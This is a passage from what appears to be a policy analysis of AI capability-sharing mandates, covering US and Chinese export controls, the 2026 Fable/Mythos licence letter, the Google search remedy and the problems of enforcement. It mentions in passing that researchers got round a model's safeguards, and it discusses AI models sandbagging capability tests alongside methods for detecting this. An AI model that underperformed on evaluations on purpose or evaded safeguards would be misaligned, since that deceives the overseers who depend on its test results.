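How much a mandate adds to leakage depends partly on how fast technology already spreads when companies try to keep it to themselves. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied this in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), using information from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew of a company's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

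Knowing how something works is easier than building on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study, used citations to measure how long research took to show up in other organisations' work. Between firms, the most common delay averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations take time to appear and miss much of what companies learn, so these figures are not directly comparable with Mansfield's. But they are consistent with the experience of Philips, which knew about the transistor years before it could make one.

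Mansfield's averages come from manufacturers of the early 1980s, whose products could not be copied in full with a single download. American AI developers may also be worse at keeping secrets. If Chinese models are 4 to 8 months behind, as estimated, Chinese developers catch up in less time than Mansfield's firms took to learn how a competitor's product worked, though part of that progress is independent invention.

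If a mandate leaked each new discovery abroad immediately, a foreign rival now six months behind could stay level with the leader for as long as the mandate lasted, even if the leader's methods would have reached its rivals within a year anyway.

### What carries over to AI

The decrees probably make domestic sharing look safer than it would be with AI. A patent is a public document, and foreign engineers could read Bell's and RCA's long before the courts intervened. The decrees gave away permission to use the inventions, and that permission can be limited to one country. Customs officers can turn back televisions that infringe an American patent, even if the manufacturer knows how to make them. Model weights and training methods have no comparable protection, because once a foreign developer has them, an American court can do little to stop it from using them in its own country.

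A closer comparison is the know-how that Bell taught at its symposia and RCA had to provide to its licensees. Bell's citizens-only meeting in 1951 shows that a company can share know-how with competitors at home while excluding foreigners. But Bell chose to admit foreign licensees the next year, and RCA voluntarily helped Japanese manufacturers from its laboratory in Tokyo. In both cases, much of what foreign competitors learned came from a company that wanted to sell it to them. A mandate that guarded against spies but left the owner free to license its technology abroad would not prevent such sales.

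The age of the technology matters too. RCA told reporters in 1958 that it had spent more than $50 million on black-and-white television and earned it back many times over. It had spent nearly $130 million on colour and had not yet earned a return. The decree was harshest on the older patents, which RCA had to license without receiving anything comparable, while future inventions could still earn royalties. This limited the damage to RCA's incentive to do new research, and it is one reason to doubt that AI developers would react as mildly if they had to share a model they had just spent billions of dollars training.

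A mandate could follow the same principle and cover only models and methods more than a year old. Chinese developers would learn little from it, because they would already have matched most of what was shared. But the leading American developers would not learn much either, so they would have almost as much reason to outspend each other as before.

The wartime programmes had advantages that a peacetime AI mandate would lack. The government bought the rubber and the bombs, so companies lost few sales by cooperating. Secrecy was also easier to justify because there was an obvious enemy. AI developers sell to customers around the world and employ researchers from many countries, including China.

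A government might try to limit the danger by making companies exchange documents but not the people who know how to use them. If AI resembles the early transistor, that would delay foreign rivals who obtained the documents, perhaps by years. It would also delay the domestic companies the mandate was supposed to help.

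## Export controls and sharing at home

Before a government can order developers to share with domestic competitors, it has to decide which competitors are domestic. Suppose an AI start-up that applies for shared technology under such a mandate is incorporated in Delaware, has a parent company based in Beijing, runs its models on servers in Malaysia, and has American, Canadian and Chinese engineers. American export rules contain at least four tests relevant to this start-up, with different results.

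| Test | Result for the start-up | Where American export rules use it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Domestic | The definition of a foreign person |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Chinese | Limits on renting out computing power abroad |
| Location of the servers | Foreign | Licences for shipping chips |
| Nationality and residence of staff | Mixed | Release of technology inside the United States |

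A foreign company could easily abuse a mandate that relied on incorporation alone by setting up a Delaware subsidiary. Checking where the parent company is headquartered would exclude that subsidiary, but not an American company with large Chinese shareholders. A test based on employees' citizenship would restrict a Canadian engineer at Google and let through an American who planned to sell what he learned.

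### Sharing with a competitor or with everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which apply inside the United States as well as at the border. When someone in the country releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat the release as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that foreign persons include organisations not incorporated in the United States and individuals who are neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

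The regulations do not cover published material, which roughly means information and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely.

Suppose the law made Anthropic give OpenAI a controlled training method, and OpenAI's team included an Indian engineer on a work visa. OpenAI might need a licence to export the method to India before that engineer could read it, even if the document never left San Francisco. If the law instead made Anthropic publish the method, nobody would need a licence, and engineers in Beijing could read it the same day.

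To keep the benefit at home, a mandate has to stop recipients from publishing what they receive. The material then does not count as published, so it can still be subject to export controls. Export law would therefore hinder a duty to share only with domestic recipients more than a duty to publish, even though the domestic duty leaks less abroad. Companies that found the export licences a nuisance might press the government to let them publish.

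In the earlier example, three competitors each needed 200 employees to use a shared method. If three in ten were foreign nationals, the licensing rule would apply to 180 of the 600. Excluding those employees would reduce leakage but slow down the companies the mandate was meant to help.

How often this would happen depends on what the government controls. In November 2026, BIS removed the only entry on its control list written for model weights, and technology not on the list can go to most countries without a licence. But BIS can require a licence from a single company, without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used such a letter to restrict a frontier model for the first time.

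### The Fable and Mythos letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack.

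At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before the company could provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company said that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic shut both models down for every customer, including Americans.

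Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the attack demonstration. If those tests are right, the letter kept foreigners from using an American model for something that a Chinese model could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the tests covered only the attack in Amazon's report, not Mythos's other capabilities.

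On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos. Anthropic could provide Mythos without a licence to its own foreign employees, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable, the version with more safeguards, in place.

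The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and had promised the government early access to future models. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

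### Separating users by nationality

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* describes a new policy that would require some users to upload identification such as a passport or driver's licence. But a driver's licence doesn't prove citizenship, and foreign nationals with permanent residence would still have been entitled to use the models.

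Business customers are harder to check because many build Claude into their own software. Anthropic can then see which company's account sent a request, but not which employee made it. A guide in the National Law Review (2026) advised companies to look for contractors, coding tools and automated systems that could pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without anyone noticing.

The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individual users. That approach would suit a sharing mandate better than a public chatbot. A mandate might have only a few recipients, and each knows its staff and has already checked their right to work. The government could approve the recipients in advance, and the law could authorise their foreign employees to use what the recipients received.

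But approving a whole organisation gives up much of the protection that the deemed export rule is meant to provide. A foreign employee of an approved company could learn a shared method and take it back to their own country. Excluding foreign employees would reduce the risk, but they might include many of the people best able to use the method. The government would have to decide how much leakage to accept to make sharing work.

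A mandate would also need to establish whether it or export controls prevail when the two conflict. If a mandate had already given OpenAI a right to use Mythos, Anthropic would have been under orders both to give OpenAI access and to withhold it from some of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI might then have lost a model it depended on, without warning and because of a safety problem at another company.

### Objections to the letter

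The Commerce Department's authority to send the letter is doubtful. The deemed export rule covers the release of technology, and someone who asks Fable a question never sees its weights or code. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), cite BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on another company's servers is not an export. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website.

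Harvard Law Review also compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, answering questions would not count as a release just because the answers can be used to distill the model. The analogy would be more convincing if distilling a model were as laborious as reconstructing source code, but the campaigns that Anthropic reported suggest that developers can distill models on a large scale.

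The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument for the government, that each answer might itself count as technology if it contained information needed to develop some other controlled item. The government would then not have to show that Anthropic had released the model. However, Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any such answers or items.

Lutnick also cited a military intelligence rule that applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, although his order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown's lawyers see some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, given what Mythos could reportedly do, but they found no precedent for extending that concern to all nationalities.

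Four members of Congress, two from each party, objected to how the department had reached its decision. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether it had conducted the review and given the public notice that the law requires before controlling an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model.

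On 23 June, the software company Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that Fable was informational material, which American sanctions law protects. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court probably had less reason to rule.

If the older BIS opinions are right, developers could give a competitor's foreign employees access to a model without a licence, but might need one to show them its weights or training methods if those were controlled. If Lutnick's interpretation is right, model access could need a licence too. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that an export could then occur even when the model and its user are both in the United States. Congress could settle the question in the mandate, and would have good reason to,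 because neither interpretation matches the risk very well. Exempting all model access ignores distillation, and requiring a licence for every foreign user would restrict many people who pose no threat.

### The November rule on rented computing power

The next change concerned chips. American companies could not sell the most advanced ones to companies based in China, but Chinese developers appeared to be free to rent them in other countries. BIS had once advised that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no hardware, software or technology.

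The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. These companies include any subsidiary whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

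The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, according to the National Law Review (2026). Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system would also exceed it. BIS adds up the capacity that covered customers use across data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large job among several buildings.

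The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a foreign data centre later starts renting out more than the threshold to covered companies, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

Chip sellers must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. BIS says its 2023 rules already required a licence when a covered company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, even remotely.

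The November rule added a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

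BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. The rule would have controlled model weights as well as chips. The repeal removed the control on weights, so by the end of 2026, U.S. restrictions on who could rent enough chips to train a model were clearer than those on who could receive the trained model.

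### A duty to rent out spare chips

Suppose a compute-sharing mandate required developers to rent a tenth of their chips to any domestic competitor that asked. The November rule would treat the same renter differently depending on where the chips were.

| Data centre | Tenant | H100s rented | Does the November data-centre rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American company | Any number | No |
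| United States | American subsidiary of a Chinese company | Any number | No |
| Malaysia | American company | Any number | No, unless it passes on too much computing power to Chinese companies |
| Malaysia | American subsidiary of a Chinese company | 700 | No |
| Malaysia | American subsidiary of a Chinese company | 800 | Yes |

Chips in an American data centre haven't been exported, so the rule as worded does not cover them. At present the owner can refuse to serve a Chinese company's American subsidiary. Under the mandate, it might have to accept the subsidiary as a customer if "domestic" meant incorporated in the United States. The Chinese company would then have a legal right to computing power that it could not rent in the same quantity in Malaysia unless someone obtained a licence. To prevent this, the mandate would need its own test of ownership or headquarters.

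If the chips were overseas, the owner would also have to ask what its American tenants did with them. A start-up might use them to run a model for customers in China, which could count as indirect access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule makes no exception for overseas data centres run by American companies. A developer reluctant to help a competitor would therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for more paperwork.

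A developer with 100,000 H100s would have to rent out 10,000 of them, about 13 times the new threshold. If a Chinese subsidiary rented only 700, its supplier might still need a licence even though that number is below the threshold. Under BIS's reading of the 2023 rules, this could happen if those chips provided more than half of the data centre's computing power.

Limiting the duty to chips in the United States would avoid most of these problems, but it would reward developers for building data centres abroad. A law could instead base the amount a developer must rent out on its chips worldwide, and require the developer to supply all of it from American data centres. A developer without enough chips there could pay for a competitor to rent them from someone else.

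### Bills in Congress

The November rule may also exceed the authority that Congress has given BIS, since it regulates a service that companies provide with chips after exporting them. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the bill had not become law. If the outgoing Congress does not pass it, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027. Without the Act, a court could still uphold the rule or could strike down part of it, and the mandate would have to work in either case.

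Another proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to countries such as China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. Unlike a compute-sharing mandate, it would have given American companies as a group first claim on new chips without making any of them share, so the developer with the most money could still have bought the most.

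### China's draft export rules

China's draft rules of 16 October 2026 would add 23 AI-related technologies to its list of technologies banned or restricted from export, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Foreign customers could still use most Chinese AI through websites and cloud services, but companies would need government approval for some transfers of the models, data or expertise that a foreign company needs to run the technology itself or reproduce it.

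A model would qualify as advanced if it met any of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights);
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency.

The draft does not identify the assessments, so a small model that did very well at one specialised task might be covered. The draft is also unclear about how regulators would count the parameters of models that use only some of them for each task. Other provisions cover chip design and methods for coordinating more than 10,000 AI chips.

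The comment period ended on 15 November. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the government expected to adopt the rules by the end of the year and issue guidance later. One requirement took effect immediately, which is that companies must register certain transfers that would put Chinese technology under foreign ownership or control, including some deals already under way. Earlier in 2026, Beijing had ordered Meta to undo its purchase, for more than $2 billion, of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

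The Chinese draft is closer to BIS's older opinions than to Lutnick's June letter, because it generally distinguishes using a model over the internet from exporting it. That makes commercial sense for Chinese developers that sell access abroad. It doesn't stop foreign users from distilling Chinese models, but that is a smaller risk for a country whose developers mostly copy from more advanced foreign models.

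The rules could change how Chinese developers share with one another. Until now they have mostly done so by publishing weights and methods for everyone. Researchers at the leading companies worry that they may have to keep separate domestic and overseas versions of the same downloadable model. If the better version stayed in China, Chinese developers could still share it with each other, and China would have something like capability sharing at home without releasing that version worldwide. The sharing would be voluntary, and someone would still have to keep the domestic version off foreign websites.

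The two governments' rules also restrict the same companies. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia may need an American licence for the computing power and Chinese approval to place an advanced model on the servers. Some developers have asked Beijing whether they can still train or run their best models on foreign-owned servers abroad. If Beijing says no, they will depend more on chips in China, which are scarcer.

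### How much room a compute lead gives

Chip controls could make a mandate easier to accept by giving the United States a larger lead, some of which it could afford to lose. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027. It then falls to 5 to 1 by 2030, or to 3 to 1 if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

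Strictly enforcing rules against smuggling and remote access, and ending sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, would raise the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the ratio would be 17:1 if Chinese production grew slowly, but 5:1 if it grew quickly. These are estimates from scenarios, and the 2030 range is wide because the ratio depends heavily on Chinese factories, which American rules only partly affect.

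We can return to the two-country model, with R = 2 and a leakage rate of 0.2, to see what the ratios could mean for a mandate. If we assume, very crudely, that each country's own capability is proportional to its computing power, a sharing rate of one half halves American capability, as it did in the fixed-prize model, while China's own effort stays the same.

| American to Chinese computing power in 2030 | American chance of winning without a mandate | With a mandate that halves American capability |
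|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 78% | 57% |
| 5 to 1 | 86% | 74% |
| 17 to 1 | 94% | 91% |

The same slowdown lowers the American chance by 21 percentage points when the ratio is 3:1, but by only 3 points when it is 17:1. In this model, raising the ratio from 6:1 to 12:1 would exactly offset halving American capability. That is the best argument for combining a mandate with strict chip controls. In reality, twice the computing power rarely makes a model twice as capable, and China might respond to the controls by spending more.

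A wider gap does much less to compensate for leaks. If American developers kept their capability but leakage rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the American chance would fall by about 19 points at a ratio of 5 to 1 and about 18 at 17 to 1. A rival short of chips still benefits from the American methods and models that reach it, and those make up a larger share of what it has. The shortage would limit how many copies of a stolen model it could run, and these estimates don't account for that limit. But Chinese engineers could still learn a leaked training method and use it on the chips they had.

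## Enforcing a duty to share

A company required to share its best training method with competitors could hand over its second best instead, and a regulator might never find out. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can check whether a company has shared its best ideas, so whether the state can enforce compliance (premise 5) depends on what the law makes companies share.

### What a regulator can observe

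AI chips come from a few suppliers, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. A server with eight Nvidia H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 of these chips need roughly 13 megawatts before cooling. An electricity meter shows that a data centre is busy, but not whether its chips are training a model, serving customers or running a competitor's job. To find that out, an inspector needs the company's job records or taps that monitor network traffic between machines. The AI Futures Project lists taps as one option, but warns that careless use could expose customers' private data.

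Very large training runs are also hard to hide. A run of 10^26 calculations, a threshold in China's draft export rules, would occupy 100,000 H100s for about a month at typical efficiency. A regulator could keep a register of such runs and ask what happened to each model. It could also compare the list of approved recipients with the company's records of who has copied the weights or used the model.

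Training methods leave fewer traces. A small team can find a better method using a tiny part of a company's computing power and explain it to colleagues in conversation. An inspector can demand every document about a method, but can't easily tell what the documents leave out. Establishing that a company has shared its best result is even harder, because the inspector would have to know about everything else the company had.

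### Complying in form only

Delay is probably the simplest way around a mandate. A company can argue over the licence terms, the recipients' security or whether a document needs redacting, and some of its objections will be reasonable. If it produces a better model every four months and takes six months to hand each one over, competitors will always receive a model the company has already replaced.

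Developers can also evade the duty by handing over material that is hard to use. Weights are less useful without the software that runs them efficiently, and thousands of pages of experimental records are little help if nobody marks the few that mattered.

If the law covers only released models, a company can keep its best one for internal use. If it covers every model above a capability threshold, the company can train a model to do badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging.

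A company could also move its research to a subsidiary abroad. Google's AI division already has its headquarters in London. Congress could apply a mandate to everything an American company controls, but American inspectors would have no automatic right to enter a British laboratory, and the British government might object to losing the research.

Companies already treat some legal duties as paperwork. The newsletter writer thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept a separate policy of its own. He expects companies to write one submission for the law and another "for real" when they need to, and doubts that any design for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it.

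The earlier model of the domestic race can illustrate how much a firm gains by cheating. Suppose three firms each spend 100 on research for a prize of 450, with r = 1 and a sharing rate of one half. If all of them obey, each has a capability of 200 and a one in three chance of winning. If one withholds everything but still receives its rivals' findings, it stays at 200 while they fall to 150. Its chance of winning rises to 40%, which adds 30 to its expected winnings. If the regulator has a 10% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed 300, or two thirds of the prize, to deter it. With a 50% chance, a fine just above 60 is enough.

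Fines that large would be hard to impose on a company that has not yet won anything, so a regulator would do better to make detection more likely. Employees could help. The AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties were harsh, interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies use their computing power. But a handful of researchers can keep a method secret, which involves far fewer people than diverting thousands of chips.

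A mandate could still work despite some cheating. If every firm in the example withheld two fifths of what it was required to share, the actual sharing rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Effective decisiveness would rise from 0.25 to about 0.44, still less than half its level without a mandate.

### Publishing safety research

The AI Futures Project's proposal for published safety research is meant to make evasion unprofitable. Companies would have to use at least 25% of their computing power for that research and at least 70% to serve outside customers, leaving at most 5% for private capability research. They could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to safety nonprofits. The group credits the idea for this minimum to Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic.

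A company that used the safety allocation for capability research would pay for all the computing while its competitors got the results for free. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published what it did. They would not have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety, which the group thinks a regulator would find very difficult.

The government would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities. Companies would publish the results of every job run on this allocation, and all the code except parts that revealed a model's architecture or that third-party auditors agreed to redact. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any progress in capabilities was published. Once the rules seemed to be producing safety research without much capability research, the government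 would raise the minimum to 25%.

The group came up with its proposals in less than a week and says it is unsure how best to implement this one, partly because companies might keep their production code out of published experiments. It considers requiring a minimum amount of safety work, without requiring publication, a competitive alternative. Auditors would then have to check that the work was about safety and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability findings.

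Even if companies had to publish their research, auditors would still have to police the rest of their computing power. A company could run its promising experiments on the 5% it may keep private. It could also have a customer use the model to generate training data and send the data back, so that work on improving the model's capabilities looked like ordinary customer service. The AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and auditors would have to enforce both bans.

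The proposal's assumptions imply a fairly high sharing rate. To estimate the proposal's effect, the group assumes that published safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. Each company would then do 5 units of private capability research and publish the equivalent of 5 more. If competitors could use the published half as well as the company that produced it, the sharing rate would be one half. Most of the slowdown would still come from the duty to serve customers, which takes computing power away from research.

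Foreign rivals could also use the published half. If three American companies' findings did not overlap, each company would benefit from 20 units of new progress, made up of its own 5 private units and all 15 published ones. A foreign developer could get the 15 published units, or three quarters of that total. If the three companies published the same findings, it could get 5 out of 10, or half. In practice it would get less, because the companies would redact some details and it would need chips and skilled staff to use the rest. The companies would also produce far fewer capability findings than they do now.

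Redactions would hide a model's architecture from American readers as well as Chinese ones. The government could instead keep the research in a closed archive for approved American companies. That would reduce leaks, but outside researchers could no longer read the work and notice when a supposed safety experiment was really about making models more capable.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a more intrusive form of inspection, in which every frontier company would give a permanent team of outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The Indian Express reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as the company's own risk assessment teams. They would report incidents and check whether the company's training and security practices matched its claims.

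Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. The AI Futures Project says METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, already had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. But according to thezvi, the companies aren't giving evaluators access to everything employees can see, partly to protect intellectual property. The White House Accord also provides for outside auditors, but an auditor can work without being embedded.

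These evaluators are there to check safety. If the law also required them to enforce a sharing mandate, they could attend research meetings and hear about methods that nobody had written down. They would be more likely than an outside regulator to notice that a company had withheld its best work. Still, a few evaluators can't follow thousands of employees, and researchers could learn what not to discuss in front of them.

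A mandate would probably make companies even more reluctant to show evaluators their secrets, because evaluators might then decide which secrets competitors received. An evaluator who had worked at several companies would also know more than any one competitor and be valuable to a foreign recruiter. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, since people can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards.

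Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have little power to enforce anything against it. The AI Futures Project notes that giving a government agency the power to compel audits might take an act of Congress. But a court has already given a group of outside experts similar powers over Google.

### The Google search remedy

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to share data and search results with competitors, including makers of AI products that answer general questions. Google must give them information about the pages in its search index and some of the data on users' behaviour that it uses to rank results. It may charge only the extra cost of supplying this data. It must also supply search results for competitors' own users, on terms no worse than it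 offers other customers.

To become a "Qualified Competitor", a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to US national security. It must reapply every year.

The judgment doesn't define a national security risk. A flexible test could exclude a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary, which a test based on place of incorporation would let in. But a flexible test could also let a government exclude a domestic company it disliked, so a sharing mandate would need published criteria and a right of appeal.

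A Technical Committee of five experts oversees the remedy. Its members can interview Google's staff, inspect its offices and systems, and study its source code. Google pays them but chooses only one directly. Unless the court approves an exception, members can't work for Google or a competitor in the six months before their appointment, while they serve, or for a year afterwards. These rules would suit embedded evaluators at AI companies too.

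The judgment addresses many of the ways to comply in form only, but the same rules would leave gaps in an AI mandate.

| Evasion | Rule in the Google judgment | What an AI developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Google must provide index data within 30 days of certifying a competitor, unless it gets more time | Dispute the certification |
| Poor documentation | Google must describe what each dataset contains and how it was sampled | Leave out what only its researchers know |
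| Inferior service | Search results must be as fast and reliable as those other customers get | Keep a better model for internal use |
| Old material | The court decides how often Google must provide user data | Replace its methods between deliveries |
| Subsidiaries | The judgment also binds Google's subsidiaries | Do the work where American inspectors can't go |

The recipients may not pass on the data without permission and may use it only for search, search advertising and AI products. They can request search results only for human users in the United States, not for automated queries. A similar rule for AI models would make it harder to distill a competitor's model, if the competitor could tell which questions came from people.

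In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its annual American queries. The limit falls over five years, so competitors have to develop their own search technology. A mandate to provide model access could include a similar limit to discourage companies from simply reselling a rival's model.

The remedy is a limited precedent for sharing AI capabilities. Its user-data provision does not require Google to disclose its algorithms, ranking signals or language models after post-training (the later stage of training that makes a model useful to customers). A capability-sharing mandate would cover secrets of that sort.

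Enforcement has also been slow. The government sued Google in 2020, and the court ruled against the company in 2024. The judgment called for the Technical Committee to be in place within 60 days, but two of its five seats were still empty in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. That month the judge declined to suspend the sharing duties during Google's appeal, because any sharing was still months away. The plaintiffs must give 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a suspension.

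Google argued that it could not undo the damage once it disclosed confidential information to competitors, according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. An AI developer could make the same argument even more strongly about its model's weights. If a court accepted it, an appeal could delay sharing until the model was obsolete.

The parties also disagree over details. Google says the enforcers' proposals go beyond what the court ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. On 16 November, the Technical Committee told the judge that generative AI companies could receive search results without being able to use them for "grounding", according to Koenig's (2026) *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*. Grounding usually means basing an AI model's answers on outside information. Perlman's (2026)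 *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* reports that the appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027.

Even applying to become a recipient can reveal secrets. A competitor has to submit its business plan, and Google wanted its outside lawyers to see these plans automatically. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) instead limited access to cases where Google believes in good faith that it needs the information to assess a recommendation. The judge also worried that competitors would tell the committee less if Google could see everything they said. An AI start-up might also hesitate to apply for OpenAI's technology if OpenAI could read its plans.

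### Pesticide data and compensation

American pesticide law lets companies make competitors pay for shared information. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must submit safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency. A later applicant can rely on that data instead of repeating the tests. Under amendments passed in 1978, the company that submitted data on a new active ingredient could block others from relying on it for ten years. It could then claim compensation until fifteen years after submission. If the two companies can't agree on an amount, an arbitrator sets it, and the law provides no formula.

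The later applicant benefits from the tests without seeing them, because the EPA consults the data in its own files. The law also forbids the agency from knowingly disclosing the data to companies that produce or sell pesticides abroad, including American ones, unless the owner agrees. An equally strict rule for AI would exclude every major developer, since they all have customers in other countries.

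Monsanto, which said it had spent more than $23 million on the data it submitted, challenged the law. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets (information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret) can be property under the Constitution. If the government takes such property for public use, it must pay the owner.

Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on when the company submitted its data. For data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, later use or disclosure could be a taking. If arbitration didn't fully compensate Monsanto, it could sue the government for the rest. For data submitted earlier or later, Monsanto could not reasonably expect the EPA to keep the secrets in the way the company wanted. The Court did not block the sharing in either case,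 because Monsanto could seek payment afterwards.

By this reasoning, an AI developer would have the strongest claim over methods it developed before Congress passed a mandate, because it would know that any later methods would have to be shared. But Monsanto voluntarily submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, whereas AI developers generally need no licence to sell their models.

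In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply the Monsanto reasoning to a programme that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop. It held that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could offer in exchange for part of the crop. AI developers could argue the same about selling models. A mandate might be safer legally if it applied only to companies that accepted something they had no right to demand, such as a large government contract. But companies that wanted to keep their secrets could then refuse the contract.

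Compensation could also undo the slowdown a mandate is meant to cause. In the three-firm model with a sharing rate of one half, each firm cuts its spending from 100 to 25, and its capability falls from 100 to 50. If a firm's two competitors each have to pay a quarter of its research costs, its cost of extra research halves, as it does with the government subsidy in the interstate example. Each firm then spends 50, and its capability returns to 100.

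A fixed payment for each shared method would not reward extra spending in this way, but arbitrators would have to set the price without basing it on research costs. If the price were too low, the developer could sue for more, and if it were too high, smaller competitors couldn't afford to use the mandate.

### Antitrust law and the Defense Production Act

Companies that share research can also break the law by agreeing to compete less. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

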